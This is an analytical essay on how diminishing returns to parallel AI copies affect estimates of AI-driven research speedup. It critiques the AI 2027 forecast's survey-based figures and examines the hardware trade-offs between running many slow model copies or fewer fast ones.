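# Diminishing returns to parallel AI copies in estimates of research speedup

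## From many fast copies to faster research

An AI company that has built one capable AI researcher can run thousands of copies at once, limited only by its computers, and each copy may work faster than a person. Research as a whole speeds up by much less than the size of this workforce suggests, because workers who share a project wait for each other, repeat each other's work and queue for the same equipment. Economists call this diminishing returns, meaning that each additional worker adds less than the one before. Forecasting how quickly AI could improve itself requires an estimate of this loss. In one widely read forecast, 900 times as much labour makes research run about 25 times as fast.

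### The forecast and its arithmetic

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about AI overtaking human ability before the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that represents whichever American firm is ahead. Lifland said in an August 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the team wanted to write a concrete scenario through to the end because few people had done so. The team thought 2027 was one of the most likely years for these events, which is a weaker claim than expecting them that year.

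OpenBrain uses its AI to do AI research, which produces a better AI that does the research faster. By March 2027, the company has an AI that can do all its coding. By August, it has one that can do the whole job of its best researchers, and by December, one that outperforms the best humans at every cognitive task. Such rapid progress over these nine months depends on how much AI speeds up research.

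The calculation behind that pace has two steps. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, first guess how long human researchers would need to get from one level of AI to the next, with no AI help and no extra hardware. Then they divide by the speedup. Take the stretch from an AI that matches the best researchers to one that is vastly better than any of them. They put it at 19 years of human work, within a range that runs from about 2 years to 380. At a steady speedup of 25, those 19 years shrink to nine months. At a speedup of 5 they shrink only to just under four years, and the same stretch of the story would run into 2031. (The forecast lets the speedup climb from 25 to 250 along the way, which brings the time down to about four months.)

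Lifland told AXRP that the forecast of this stage came late in the project, when shifting the story by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting. The forecast helped to space out the milestones, but it mostly set out the authors' reasoning. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that it relies heavily on intuitive judgement. The conversion from labour to speed is therefore best read as an argument for the story's pace rather than a formula that produced it, and the story is only as believable as that argument.

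The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model it revises. Much of the delay comes from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before then.

### Copies, agents and speed

A *copy* is one running instance of an AI model. An *agent* is an AI worker that carries out whole tasks, and AI 2027 counts it as the equivalent of one researcher. An agent may use several copies at once, for instance by having each attempt a problem and keeping the best attempt. In the story, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies in March 2027, which amount to 50,000 agents, or four copies per agent, although a footnote in the AI Futures Project's PDF edition gives roughly eight. Either way, some of the benefit of running copies in parallel is already included in each agent's better or faster work, so it would be a mistake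 to count it again as extra workers.

*Parallel labour* is the number of agents working at the same time. *Serial speed* is how fast a single agent finishes a task, compared with a human. An agent that produces text a hundred times as fast as a person may have a serial speed of 30, or of 3, if most of that text is false starts. Kokotajlo and Lifland leave the time an agent spends waiting for experiments to run out of serial speed, so an agent with a serial speed of 30 won't complete a month-long research project in a day if three weeks of that month were spent training a test model.

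Two milestones in the forecast combine these quantities. A *superhuman coder* does the coding part of AI research, which excludes choosing experiments, as well as the company's best human coder. Using 5% of its computing power, the company must be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, each at 30 times the speed of that top coder. A *superhuman AI researcher* meets the same standard of numbers and speed for everything the best human researcher does, including choosing experiments. The 50,000 agents are about 30 times OpenBrain's projected research staff, which implies about 1,700 people.

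Multiplying 30 by 30 gives the 900-fold increase in labour. The resulting *research speedup* is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. If one week with AI brings as much progress as five weeks without it, the speedup is 5. AI 2027 calls this the AI R&D progress multiplier and puts it at 25 for the superhuman AI researcher, a figure that also accounts for how skilled the agents are and how similar they are to one another.

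The research speedup includes the time that experiments take, which serial speed does not. It covers only software (better algorithms and data), not the purchase of more chips. The AI Futures Project attributes about half of past AI progress to more computing power, so a fourfold speedup in software speeds up overall progress roughly twofold.

The speedup is also a ratio, so it doesn't fall merely because research gets harder for humans and AI alike as the easy discoveries run out. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a training cost that halves every year under human research. With a speedup of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days until, after five or ten halvings, the AI ran into the same limits that humans would have reached years later. These diminishing returns over time leave the speedup at 100. The *parallelization penalty* is a different loss, the amount by which the increase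 in progress falls short of the increase in workers at any one moment.

### Why twice the workers do not bring twice the progress

Suppose a cook makes a large lasagne. Chopping the vegetables takes an hour, assembling the layers takes another, and baking takes a third. A second cook halves the chopping time but can't help with the layers, since each has to go on top of the last. The lasagne is ready after two and a half hours instead of three, so doubling the cooks has made the work 1.2 times as fast. Thirty cooks would need two hours and two minutes.

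A single cook who worked 30 times as fast would finish sooner, because speed shortens the layering as well as the chopping. Dinner would take an hour and four minutes, nearly all of it baking. Extra workers and extra speed are therefore not interchangeable, even when they add the same nominal amount of labour.

In research, the layers are the steps that must follow one another. An engineer writes some code, runs it, and looks at the result before knowing what to write next. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe AI research as such loops inside larger loops: quick trial runs to find the bugs, then a small training run lasting perhaps a week, then a larger test of whatever worked. More agents can run more loops side by side, but they can't begin the third round of a loop before the second has ended. Faster agents shorten the thinking and coding within each round, but not the training run.

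More workers also need more coordination. Somebody has to divide the work, pass on what the others need to know and fit the pieces together. Copies of an AI have an advantage over people here, because a new copy can start with everything its predecessor knew. AI 2027 doesn't assume that this advantage solves the problem. In its story, large-scale coordination is one of the weaknesses of the AI that reaches the superhuman coder milestone, and OpenBrain trains it on research problems that a thousand copies have to solve together.

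Another loss comes from *duplication*, where several workers find the same idea or make the same mistake. Economists call this "stepping on toes". A shared record of results prevents some of it. By June 2027 in the story, OpenBrain's human researchers propose ideas and are promptly told that the AIs tested them three weeks earlier. A shared record helps less with mistakes that everyone makes. Human colleagues differ in training and temperament, so one may notice what another has missed, but copies of a single model tend to share blind spots. A thousand copies may therefore agree on a wrong answer, and their agreement is little better as evidence than one copy's opinion.

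The last cause is limited *experiment compute*, the computing power a company has for running research experiments. Adding agents doesn't increase it, so with 30 times as many agents, each has a thirtieth as much. The total may even shrink, because the agents also need chips to run on. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies thinking at about 50 times human speed by September 2027, but they speed up software progress only about 50 times because the company is so short of compute for experiments.

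This shortage of compute limits faster agents as well as larger numbers of them, because an agent that thinks 30 times as fast has a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of its own thinking. The other three causes apply mainly to adding more agents. Even with a fixed amount of compute, extra labour can still produce more knowledge. Agents with spare time can check an experiment for bugs before it starts, design it to answer more questions, or stop it once the answer is clear.

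### Putting the penalty on one scale

Estimates of the penalty come in many forms, but they can be compared using an exponent. If multiplying the number of workers by N, with experiment compute fixed, multiplies the pace of progress by N^p, then p is the *overall exponent*. There is no penalty when p is 1, extra workers add nothing when p is 0, and they slow progress when p is negative. The table gives some values between 0 and 1.

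| Exponent p | Progress from twice the workers | Progress from 30 times the workers | Time for what used to take a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 30 times | 12 days |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 5.5 times | about 2 months |
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 2.8 times | about 4 months |
| 0 | no gain | no gain | a year |

A manager who has only seen teams double would have trouble telling an exponent of 0.3 from one of 0.5, because the difference is small at that scale. With 30 times the workers, an exponent of 0.5 yields about twice the progress of an exponent of 0.3.

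The exponent p is the logarithm of the observed gain in progress divided by the logarithm of the increase in workers. If ten times the staff doubled the pace, p would be log 2 / log 10, or about 0.30, and 30 times the staff would be expected to multiply the pace by about 2.8.

Using "could expect" here means assuming that the exponent stays the same however many workers are added, which may not be true. In the lasagne example, going from one cook to two gives an exponent of 0.26, but going from one to thirty gives 0.11, because the chopping soon takes almost no time while the other steps take as long as before. An exponent measured on a small increase can therefore overstate the speedup from a large one. It applies to the range in which it was measured, and most organisations never increase their workforce 30-fold in one step.

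A second exponent, easy to mistake for p, converts extra workers into an equivalent gain in speed. With a *labour exponent* of λ (lambda), having N times as many workers is equivalent to making the same workers N^λ times faster, before accounting for any shortage of computing power. If λ is 0.5, having 30 times as many agents is equivalent to making every agent 5.5 times faster. The 900-fold increase in AI 2027 would then shrink to 30 times 5.5, or about 164, and the shortage of experiment compute would reduce it further.

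How far p falls below λ depends on how much pure speed raises progress when compute is fixed. If λ is 0.5, having thirty times as many agents is equivalent to making every worker 5.5 times faster. If that speedup raised progress only by a factor of 2.3, the square root of 5.5, p would be 0.25. In general, p is λ multiplied by the exponent for pure speed, which is also 0.5 in this example. Two forecasters who quote 0.5 and 0.25 may therefore be describing the same laboratory, one giving λ and the other p.

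Sources often confuse p and λ, or use different letters for the same quantity. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, raises labour to a power α, which it describes as the diminishing returns to more labour. Compute enters the same formula as a separate factor with its own exponent. If compute is held fixed and labour is multiplied by N, research output is multiplied by N^α, so this α is p, not λ. Reading it as λ and then subtracting something for scarce compute would count the compute shortage twice.

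## The AI 2027 estimate: surveys and judgement

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the research speedup of a superhuman AI researcher in three ways and got 417, 26 and 24. For the 417, they listed ways such an AI could save time, from catching bugs early to choosing better experiments. They guessed a range for each and multiplied them together, starting from the speedup of 5 that they give the superhuman coder. They dropped the result because it "feels too high". The other two estimates draw on surveys of AI researchers, and since they were close, the forecast uses 25.

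Only the calculation behind the figure of 26 separates the effect of extra copies from the effects of other factors. It starts with a company of human researchers and changes one factor at a time.

| Change to the company | Factor | 90% interval | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | 7 | none given | 7 |
| There are 30 times as many workers | 3 | 1.5 to 6 | 21 |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 | 1.25 to 5 | 52.5 |
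| The workers are mostly copies of each other | about 0.49 | 0.25 to 0.95 | 26 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland give the last factor only as a range, 0.25 to 0.95. The 0.49 is the geometric mean of the two ends (the square root of 0.25 × 0.95), which is the middle of the range when factors multiply, and it reproduces their total of 26. Their text has 0.28 where their table has 0.25, and using 0.28 would make the total 27. Their 90% interval for the whole product is 8 to 139.

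The parallelization penalty is in the second row, where 30 times the workers bring 3 times the progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland chose the 3 by thinking about what the extra workers could usefully do, without using a formula or a survey. They add these workers to a staff that already works 30 times as fast, so the 3 can be interpreted only together with the 7.

### Thirty times the speed

Kokotajlo and Lifland used two informal polls to estimate how much researchers would lose if they had a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of work.

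In the larger poll, on Twitter, 185 respondents estimated how much faster their research would go with ten times as much compute. About 26% answered less than 20% faster, 37% said more than twice as fast, and the rest fell in between. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the median between 1.2 and 2 times as fast, towards the upper end. In the smaller poll, six AI safety researchers on Slack gave a median of 1.18 times as fast with ten times the compute. They also estimated their speed with a tenth of the compute, and the median was 0.6 times the current speed.

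The calculation needs an answer to the reverse question, because fast workers have less compute per hour of work rather than more. It therefore barely uses the 185 Twitter replies and relies mainly on the six Slack answers. One respondent gave two of these, saying that theoretical research would not slow down and empirical research would run at half speed. The six answers ranged from 0.2 to 1.

Kokotajlo and Lifland then lowered the 0.6 to 0.4, reasoning that researchers at frontier AI companies depend on compute more than safety researchers do. Lowering it is reasonable, but the size of the reduction is a guess.

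The last step extrapolates the answer from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth. If every tenfold cut leaves 40% of the speed, a thirtyfold cut leaves 0.4 raised to the power log₁₀ 30 (about 1.48), which is 0.26. Kokotajlo and Lifland give 0.22 instead, and round 30 × 0.22 to 7. The factor should be 7.7. The error is small and works against their own conclusion, since correcting it raises the total from 26 to about 29.

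The choice of 0.4 matters far more. If the Slack median of 0.6 were used unadjusted, the speed factor would be 14 and the total 52. If the answer about theoretical research were excluded, since it has little to do with training frontier models, the median would be 0.5 and the speed factor 11. The most pessimistic answer, 0.2, gives a speed factor of less than 3.

The extrapolation may also be too generous. In the Slack poll, ten times more compute added 18% to people's speed, while ten times less reduced it by 40%. In these answers, compute matters more as it gets scarcer. If that pattern continues beyond a tenfold cut, a thirtyfold cut would reduce speed by more than the formula predicts, and the factor would be lower than 7.7.

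After making the estimate, Kokotajlo and Lifland remembered that AI agents don't sleep or take weekends off, so an agent that works 30 times as fast as a person does 60 or 100 times as much work in a week. Lifland would therefore raise the 7 to about 10, which would bring the total to 37. Kokotajlo would leave it at 7, partly because extra hours are worth less than faster thinking, and partly because the poll was about a tenfold cut in compute and a hundredfold cut is too far from what people were asked about. Their formula, with the arithmetic corrected, gives about 12 for 60 times the speed.

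A factor of 7 from 30 times the speed corresponds to an exponent of log 7 / log 30, or 0.57, and the corrected factor of 7.7 corresponds to 0.60. A more recent assessment, from July, of how much AI helps researchers at Anthropic (METR, 2026) includes a guess that the company's research speedup would reach 2 when each researcher had become about 3.5 times as productive, which gives a similar exponent of 0.55. This is one person's guess and covers a much smaller increase than AI 2027's, but that person could observe a company whose researchers were already using AI heavily.

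### Thirty times the agents

Kokotajlo and Lifland begin this step with the old remark that nine women can't make a baby in a month. They assume that experiment compute is the bottleneck by then, and they name four things that 30 times as many agents could do about it:

- watch experiments while they run, argue about what the results mean, and stop each one as soon as starting the next would be worth more
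- put 30 times as much thought into the design of each experiment, so that it has no bugs, tests the right hypothesis and rules out other explanations
- analyse the results better and choose better what to do next
- push ahead with research that needs no costly experiments, such as the theory of machine learning, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and the design of tests for AI systems

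AI 2027 goes from this list to a factor of 3, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6, without showing how much each item contributes. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped to write the scenario, traces the belief in large speedups partly to surveys and partly to "armchair attempts to enumerate possibilities". Lifland likewise told AXRP that the speedups came from rough calculations and surveys. The estimate for the extra agents rests only on the armchair reasoning.

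If 30 times as many agents speed up research by a factor of 3, the overall exponent p is 0.32, and the interval of 1.5 to 6 implies a range of 0.12 to 0.53. Doubling the number of agents would then raise the pace of research by 25%, with a range of 9% to 44%. The exponent for speed was 0.57, so the labour exponent λ is 0.32 / 0.57, or about 0.56. Having 30 times as many agents is therefore equivalent to making the existing ones about 7 times faster.

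The order of the steps gives some reason to guess lower than 3. By the time the extra agents arrive, the existing ones already think 30 times as fast as people while sharing the same chips, so each experiment already gets 30 times as much thought as it does today. Agents are already watching every run and checking every design. The extra agents raise the thought per experiment from 30 times the present level to 900 times, and agents would probably find fewer bugs with this second thirtyfold increase than with the first. This objection applies to three of the four uses on the list.

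The fourth is not, because theory and interpretability can use more labour without more chips. A company with a huge surplus of labour would presumably shift towards such research. Lifland gives this as a reason to expect faster progress than predicted by the model that replaced AI 2027's, which he introduced in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). How much the shift would speed up progress depends on whether such research can make AI more capable, and one of the list's three examples, tests for AI systems, mostly measures capability rather than increasing it.

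All four items are also benefits, and none covers the overhead of running a much larger organisation. The bottom of the interval, 1.5, gives little weight to the possibility that this overhead cancels nearly all of the gain. Kokotajlo and Lifland may have allowed for it without saying so when they settled on 3.

In the discarded estimate of 417, they guessed a larger benefit from having more agents. They gave a factor of 2 to 8 for the improvement in research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them) that comes purely from the number of agents, and they estimated debugging, smaller experiments and more elaborate experiments separately. The same two people gave quite different values for nearly the same question, depending on how finely they divided it.

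### The best researchers, all alike

The next factor draws on a survey that Kokotajlo and Lifland ran between November 2024 and March 2025. They asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best people, compared with everyone being at the company's median. Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected an answer of 4, but the median answer was 6.25.

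A real company is somewhere between one staffed entirely by median researchers and one staffed entirely by copies of its best. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume it is halfway between them on a multiplicative scale, so raising everyone to the best researcher's level gives a factor of 2.5, the square root of 6.25. If they had kept their own prior guess of 4, the factor would have been 2 and the total 21. These eight people know the colleagues they were comparing, but none of them has seen a company staffed entirely by its best researcher. Some of what makes that person valuable, such as having the final say on which experiments get the chips, also can't belong to everyone at once.

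Kokotajlo and Lifland then apply a discount for sameness, because copies share blind spots. They write that they "wildly guess" at the size of this loss, and their range changes the total greatly, from 13 at 0.25 to 50 at 0.95. For the superhuman coder they had guessed a much milder 0.8 to 1. Experiments with teams of AI agents now provide some evidence that they did not have.

AI 2027's two guesses about copies are a factor of 3 for their number and 0.49 for their sameness, which multiply to about 1.5. By AI 2027's own factors, a company that kept its present number of researchers and their variety of outlook, but had them all work at the level of the best and 30 times as fast, would speed up research 17.5 times. Replacing those researchers with 30 times as many near-identical AIs would raise the speedup only to 26 times. The net exponent on the number of researchers is therefore about 0.11.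 At the pessimistic end of the sameness range, it is negative, since 3 × 0.25 is less than 1.

The extra copies may not account for the whole discount, because a company that replaced its human staff one for one with a single AI model would also suffer from a lack of variety. On AI 2027's numbers, the contribution of copies is therefore between 1.5 and 3, depending on what they are compared with.

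### Five interviews

For the estimate of 24, Kokotajlo and Lifland used a survey conducted by others, who had asked directly about 30 copies at 30 times the speed. The original report is *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. In March 2024, the interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies of each employee had taken over the company's work, each as able as the original and thinking 30 times as fast. In this scenario, compute for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have enough additional compute to run the copies.

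Each researcher first discussed a large project from their past and what would still have held it up. The interviewers then asked how long the company would need, in this imagined world, to make progress that would normally take 3, 10 or 30 years, though not everyone kept to those periods.

| Researcher | Shortest period answered | Speedup | Ten years of progress | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
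| 1 | 3 years in 2 years | 1.5 | 4 or 5 years | 2 to 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 | no answer | |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 years | 20 | no answer | |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3 years | 10 | 3 or 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1 year | 3 | 1 or 2 years | 5 to 10 |

The log-mean, or geometric mean, of the five shortest-period answers is 5. It is the fifth root of their product, which keeps one large answer from dominating. Using the ten-year answers where they exist gives almost the same figure, but only because two differences nearly cancel. Researcher 4 expected the speedup to fall from 10 to about 3 over the longer period, and researcher 5 expected it to grow from 3 to about 7.

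Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the estimate of 5 to convert it from overall AI progress to software progress alone. They then multiplied by 2.5, giving 25, because the interviewees had imagined copies of the existing staff, whereas the superhuman AI researcher is as good as the best of them. Their simulation, which used ranges instead of single numbers, gave 24, with a 90% interval of 5 to 112.

Doubling the overall speedup slightly overstates the software speedup. If compute contributes half of normal progress and continues at its normal pace, and software progress goes s times as fast, overall progress goes (1 + s)/2 times as fast. An overall speedup of 5 therefore corresponds to a software speedup of 9 rather than 10, and an overall speedup of 1.5 corresponds to 2 rather than 3. Converting each of the five answers this way gives a log-mean of 8.4 and a final estimate of 21.

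A more serious problem is that Kokotajlo and Lifland corrected this calculation for the AI researchers' higher quality but not for their similarity to each other, although they had just corrected for similarity in the other calculation. The interviewees imagined 30 copies of every employee, which preserves the variety of the existing staff. With the same discount of 0.49, the 24 would be about 12.

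AI 2027 describes the agreement between 26 and 24 as surprising and treats it as a reason for confidence. Most of the agreement comes from this omission. The only question both methods address is how much faster research would go at a company with 30 copies of each present employee, all working at 30 times the speed. The step-by-step method gives 21, from a factor of 7 for speed and 3 for copies, while the interviews give 10, about half as much. If the 7 for speed and the interviewees' 10 are both right, the extra copies contribute a factor of only 10 / 7, or about 1.4, and p is 0.1. The interviews can't confirm this split, because nobody asked the five researchers about speed and number of copies separately. Their answer fits equally well with a factor of 3 for copies and a little over 3 for speed.

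The interviewers also asked about particular savings one by one: no bugs, better-designed experiments, smaller experiments where possible, and better allocation of people and chips. When Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied each person's answers together, the log-mean was 14, nearly three times the direct answer. The extra detail is not a good reason to prefer the larger number. Forethought notes that most of the itemised figures refer only to the experimental part of a project. Researcher 3's items multiply to between 400 and 20,000, against that person's overall answer of 20, while researcher 5's multiply to about 1.5, against an overall answer of 3. Savings also overlap (an experiment that nobody runs has no bugs to fix), which people are not prompted to notice when they consider them one at a time, and the 417 figure has the same weakness.

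The interviewees' reasons are more useful than their totals. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said there was already a backlog of jobs waiting for chips. Another thought that fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model on a narrower task, uses little compute and is short of talent, so a large increase in AI labour could produce many more specialised models. The interviewees disagreed about working in parallel. One warned that extra workers might make work for each other, reviewing each other's code until the whole project slowed down. One expected large gains from an organisation of AIs, because human companies lose so much to poor communication and to teams pursuing their own interests. The same researcher added that most progress comes from a few exceptional experiments that companies run anyway.

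### How much the total depends on each guess

The table changes one input of the step-by-step estimate at a time and leaves the others as published.

| Change | Research speedup |
|---|---|
| None | 26 |
| Correct arithmetic for speed (7.7 instead of 7) | 29 |
| Lifland's allowance for round-the-clock work (10) | 37 |
| Slack poll's median of 0.6 without adjustment (14) | 52 |
| Extra agents worth 6 | 52 |
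| Extra agents worth 1.5 | 13 |
| Extra agents worth nothing | 9 |
| Sameness factor of 0.95 | 50 |
| Sameness factor of 0.25 | 13 |

Even if the extra agents added nothing, speed and quality would still give a speedup of 9. At a steady speedup of 9, the part of the story after the superhuman AI researcher arrives would take about two years, compared with nine months at 25. The guess about copies therefore changes the time by a factor of 3, as much as any other single guess except the one about speed.

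Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses the same surveys but chooses a lower number. It also estimates the speedup from 30 copies of each researcher at 30 times the speed, with no improvement in quality. It lists 10 from the interviewees' direct answers, 28 from their itemised answers, 21 from AI 2027's polls (evidently the 7 × 3) and 15 from a simple economic model. It adopts 8, within a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would have made the easiest improvements before the full workforce arrived. Applying AI 2027's factors for quality and sameness to 8 instead of 21 gives about 10.

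The same paper shows how easily such figures change when repeated. It reports that researchers expected 40% slower progress with a tenth of the compute, which is the raw Slack answer of 60% of normal speed. But the 21 depends on the adjusted figure of 40% of normal speed. The raw answer would have given 42.

Five, six or eight answers give only a rough estimate. Leaving out researcher 3 lowers the log-mean of the five interviewees' answers from 5 to 3.5. If the five were a random sample of researchers at AI companies, the usual 95% interval for the log-mean would run from about 1.4 to 18. But the interviewers found them through their own professional networks, and Forethought thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed friends. Asking more people of the same kind would narrow the interval but would not correct for how they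 were chosen.

Asking people how much faster they would go can also mislead because speed differs from value. METR (2026), in a May survey of AI use, distinguishes how fast people finish tasks from the value of what they produce. It expects answers about speed to run high because people with AI help take on tasks that AI does quickly but that weren't worth doing before. A poll about "overall research progress" is closer to measuring value, but it leaves each respondent to convert speed into value.

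All five interviewees expected 900 times the labour to produce at most 20 times the progress, and four expected 10 times or less. People who do this work evidently don't believe that labour alone sets its pace, and an estimate in the hundreds would need strong evidence to outweigh their view. But the surveys can't be used to distinguish a factor of 1.5 for extra copies from a factor of 6, because nobody asked the respondents about that. A poll could have asked researchers what they would do with 29 more colleagues of equal ability and no more chips.

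*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, a newer work by the same authors, also relies on judgement and describes most of its parameters that lack data as intuitive guesses. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) observes that hardly anyone has studied how well research divides among parallel workers, and he proposes an experiment to measure it. The experimenter would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and record how far each group gets in a fixed time.

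## Fewer fast copies or many slow ones

The superhuman AI researcher comes with 30 times the agents and 30 times the speed, but the same chips can run more copies more slowly, or fewer copies faster. A company that gains little from extra copies can therefore trade some of them for speed and avoid part of the parallelization penalty. How much of the penalty it avoids depends on how many copies it has to give up for the added speed.

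### How chips trade copies for speed

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. For every token, the chip must read all the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the model) from memory. With only one copy running, this reading takes far longer than the arithmetic. The chip can use each reading for a group of copies, called a batch, and produce the next token for all of them together. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, shows that in the simplest case a bigger batch doesn't slow the copies until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Beyond that size, adding copies slows them all down without making tokens any cheaper.

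Long tasks increase the amount of data the chip has to read. Each copy has a KV cache, which holds intermediate results for the text processed so far, and the chip has to store this cache and reread it for every token. Memory therefore limits the number of copies. If the caches don't fit, the chip must fetch parts of them from slower memory, which slows down every copy.

To make the copies faster, a company can shrink the batch, so that there are fewer notes to read, and split the model over several chips that each read a part of it. The chips then have to exchange results several times in each layer of the model, and each exchange takes longer as the group grows. Erdil's simple model puts the time per token on N chips at

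T = R/N + 2a(√N − 1)

where R is the time one chip would need to read the whole model, and a is the delay for one message between neighbouring chips multiplied by the number of exchanges per token. The first term falls as chips are added and the second rises, so there is a fastest group size, N = (R/a)^(2/3). Adding chips beyond that makes the model slower at any price.

A model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers would need about 39 milliseconds per reading on one Nvidia H100 chip, if it fitted, and each copy would produce 26 tokens a second. With four exchanges per layer and a delay of a millionth of a second per message, the fastest group has about 25 chips and gives each copy about 240 tokens a second. Compared with single chips, each copy runs nine times as fast but there are 25 times fewer copies, so each token takes almost three times as much chip time. According to Erdil, the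 fastest commercial service on Nvidia chips in 2024 ran a model of this size at about 150 tokens a second and one with 8 billion parameters at about 400.

### The break-even point

Dean (2025) works through a much larger case in *Compute Forecast*, the AI 2027 supplement on computing power. He imagines 1,000 chips of a type he expected the leading company to design for itself by 2027. Each has 17.8 terabytes of memory and can read 720 terabytes a second, as much as 200 H100s. The model has 10 trillion parameters and takes up 5 terabytes.

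At the slow end, each chip runs the whole model and has 11 terabytes left for notes, enough for 440 copies with 20,000 tokens of text each. The chip reads 16 terabytes to generate one token for every copy, which it can do 45 times a second. At the fast end, ten chips share the model and run only ten copies. Together they read 5.3 terabytes per token at ten times the rate of a single chip, so each copy generates 1,350 tokens a second.

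| Setting | Chips sharing a model | Copies on 1,000 chips | Tokens a second per copy | Tokens a second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| Middle | 10 | 10,000 | 960 | 9.6 million |
| Fast | 10 | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

The slow and fast rows come from Dean. The middle row is an addition that follows from his method if ten chips serve 100 copies instead of ten copies.

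Dean doesn't calculate which setting gets more research done, but his figures and the labour exponent λ give a rough answer. The fast setting has 30 times the speed and 1/440 as many copies. Running 440 times as many copies is worth a 440^λ-fold gain in speed, so the two settings are equal when 440^λ = 30, or λ = log 30 / log 440 = 0.56. If λ is lower than that, the fast setting gets more done. At λ = 0.4, the extra copies are worth only an 11-fold gain in speed, so the fast setting gets 2.6 times as much research done. At λ = 0.7, they are worth a 71-fold gain, and the slow setting gets 2.4 times as much done.

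AI 2027's guesses about copies and speed also implied a λ of about 0.56, which must be a coincidence, since the two calculations have nothing in common. Under those guesses, a company would value 440,000 slow copies and 1,000 fast ones equally.

A company would probably choose the middle setting. It beats the slow one at any λ below 0.81 and the fast one at any λ above 0.15, and at 0.56 it is worth about 2.6 times as much as either. This is because splitting a model over ten chips gives ten times the speed with a tenth as many copies, which is a good trade whenever there is any parallelization penalty. But cutting the batch from 100 to 10 gives up nine-tenths of the remaining copies for 40% more speed.

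This comparison assumes that λ stays the same over a 440-fold range, that every copy is equally capable, and that a copy writing tokens twice as fast finishes its work twice as fast. The hardware figures are also simplified, and changing them one at a time moves the break-even point between fewer fast copies and many slow ones a lot.

| Change to Dean's figures | Break-even λ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
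| Slow copies run at half speed because the arithmetic can't keep up | 0.67 |
| Each copy needs room for 200,000 tokens instead of 20,000 | 0.81 |
| Messages between chips take as long as in Erdil's model | 0.24 |

Dean counts only the time spent reading memory. At about two operations per parameter per token, the slow setting needs about four times the chips' rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. Less precise 4-bit arithmetic might provide that, but only if the chips constantly ran at their theoretical maximum, so halving the speed is reasonable. Allowing more room for text is also realistic for an agent that works on a large program for days. Both changes favour fewer, faster copies.

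The last row matters most, and it counts against fast copies. Dean assumes that ten chips can exchange results without delay. His model has 250 layers, so with four exchanges per layer it needs 1,000 exchanges per token. At 1,350 tokens a second, each exchange would have to take less than a millionth of a second, which is shorter than Erdil's delay for a single message. With Erdil's delays, the fast copies would manage only about 200 tokens a second, and the middle setting would beat the slow one only at a λ below 0.38. Better networks, or models with fewer exchanges per layer, would recover some of the lost speed. But the case for converting copies into speed depends far more on communication between chips than on memory, which Dean's calculation mostly covers.

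### Tokens a second and tasks a day

The forecast's milestones give serial speed as a multiple of human speed, which is different from token speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect OpenBrain's 200,000 copies to run at about 400 tokens a second, and they count the resulting 50,000 agents as working 30 times as fast as the best humans. A footnote in the AI Futures Project's PDF edition describes the same copies as running at 30 times human thinking speed. These figures imply that a person thinks at about 13 tokens a second, while Dean's imply 10 to 12. Such rates are more a convention than a measurement, because nobody can count the tokens in human thought.

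Thinking speed is an even less reliable guide to task speed, which also depends on how many tokens an agent uses on checks and false starts. An agent can also use its four copies to finish sooner, so some of the trade-off between copies and speed happens within each agent.

Dean's counts differ from the story's. He estimates 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in the first quarter of 2027, rising to 600,000 at 430 by the last quarter as the models get smaller and the company gets more chips. In his summary, he puts the figure at about a million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of the year. Multiplying copies by speed gives 69 million tokens a second for Dean's first quarter and 80 million for Kokotajlo and Lifland, so these estimates differ mainly in how they divide a similar total between number of copies and speed.

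Dean "naively" assumes that OpenBrain values copies and speed about equally throughout 2027. He expects a slight shift towards speed in 2028, because each extra copy will add less and factories will start producing hardware designed in the second half of 2027. But his own assumptions give a reason to shift earlier. If chips could exchange results without delay and λ were 0.56, the middle setting would be about a third better than his choice for early 2027.

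Special hardware can run AIs faster still, but it is expensive. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention a small population of AIs running at up to 2,000 tokens a second on chips like those of Cerebras, which makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer. These chips have extremely fast memory but little of it. Dean lists the current one as having 44 gigabytes and costing $2 million to $3 million. Storing his 5-terabyte model would take 114 of them, or roughly $230 million to $340 million of hardware, not counting the memory needed for its notes.

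### Whether a heavy penalty favours speed

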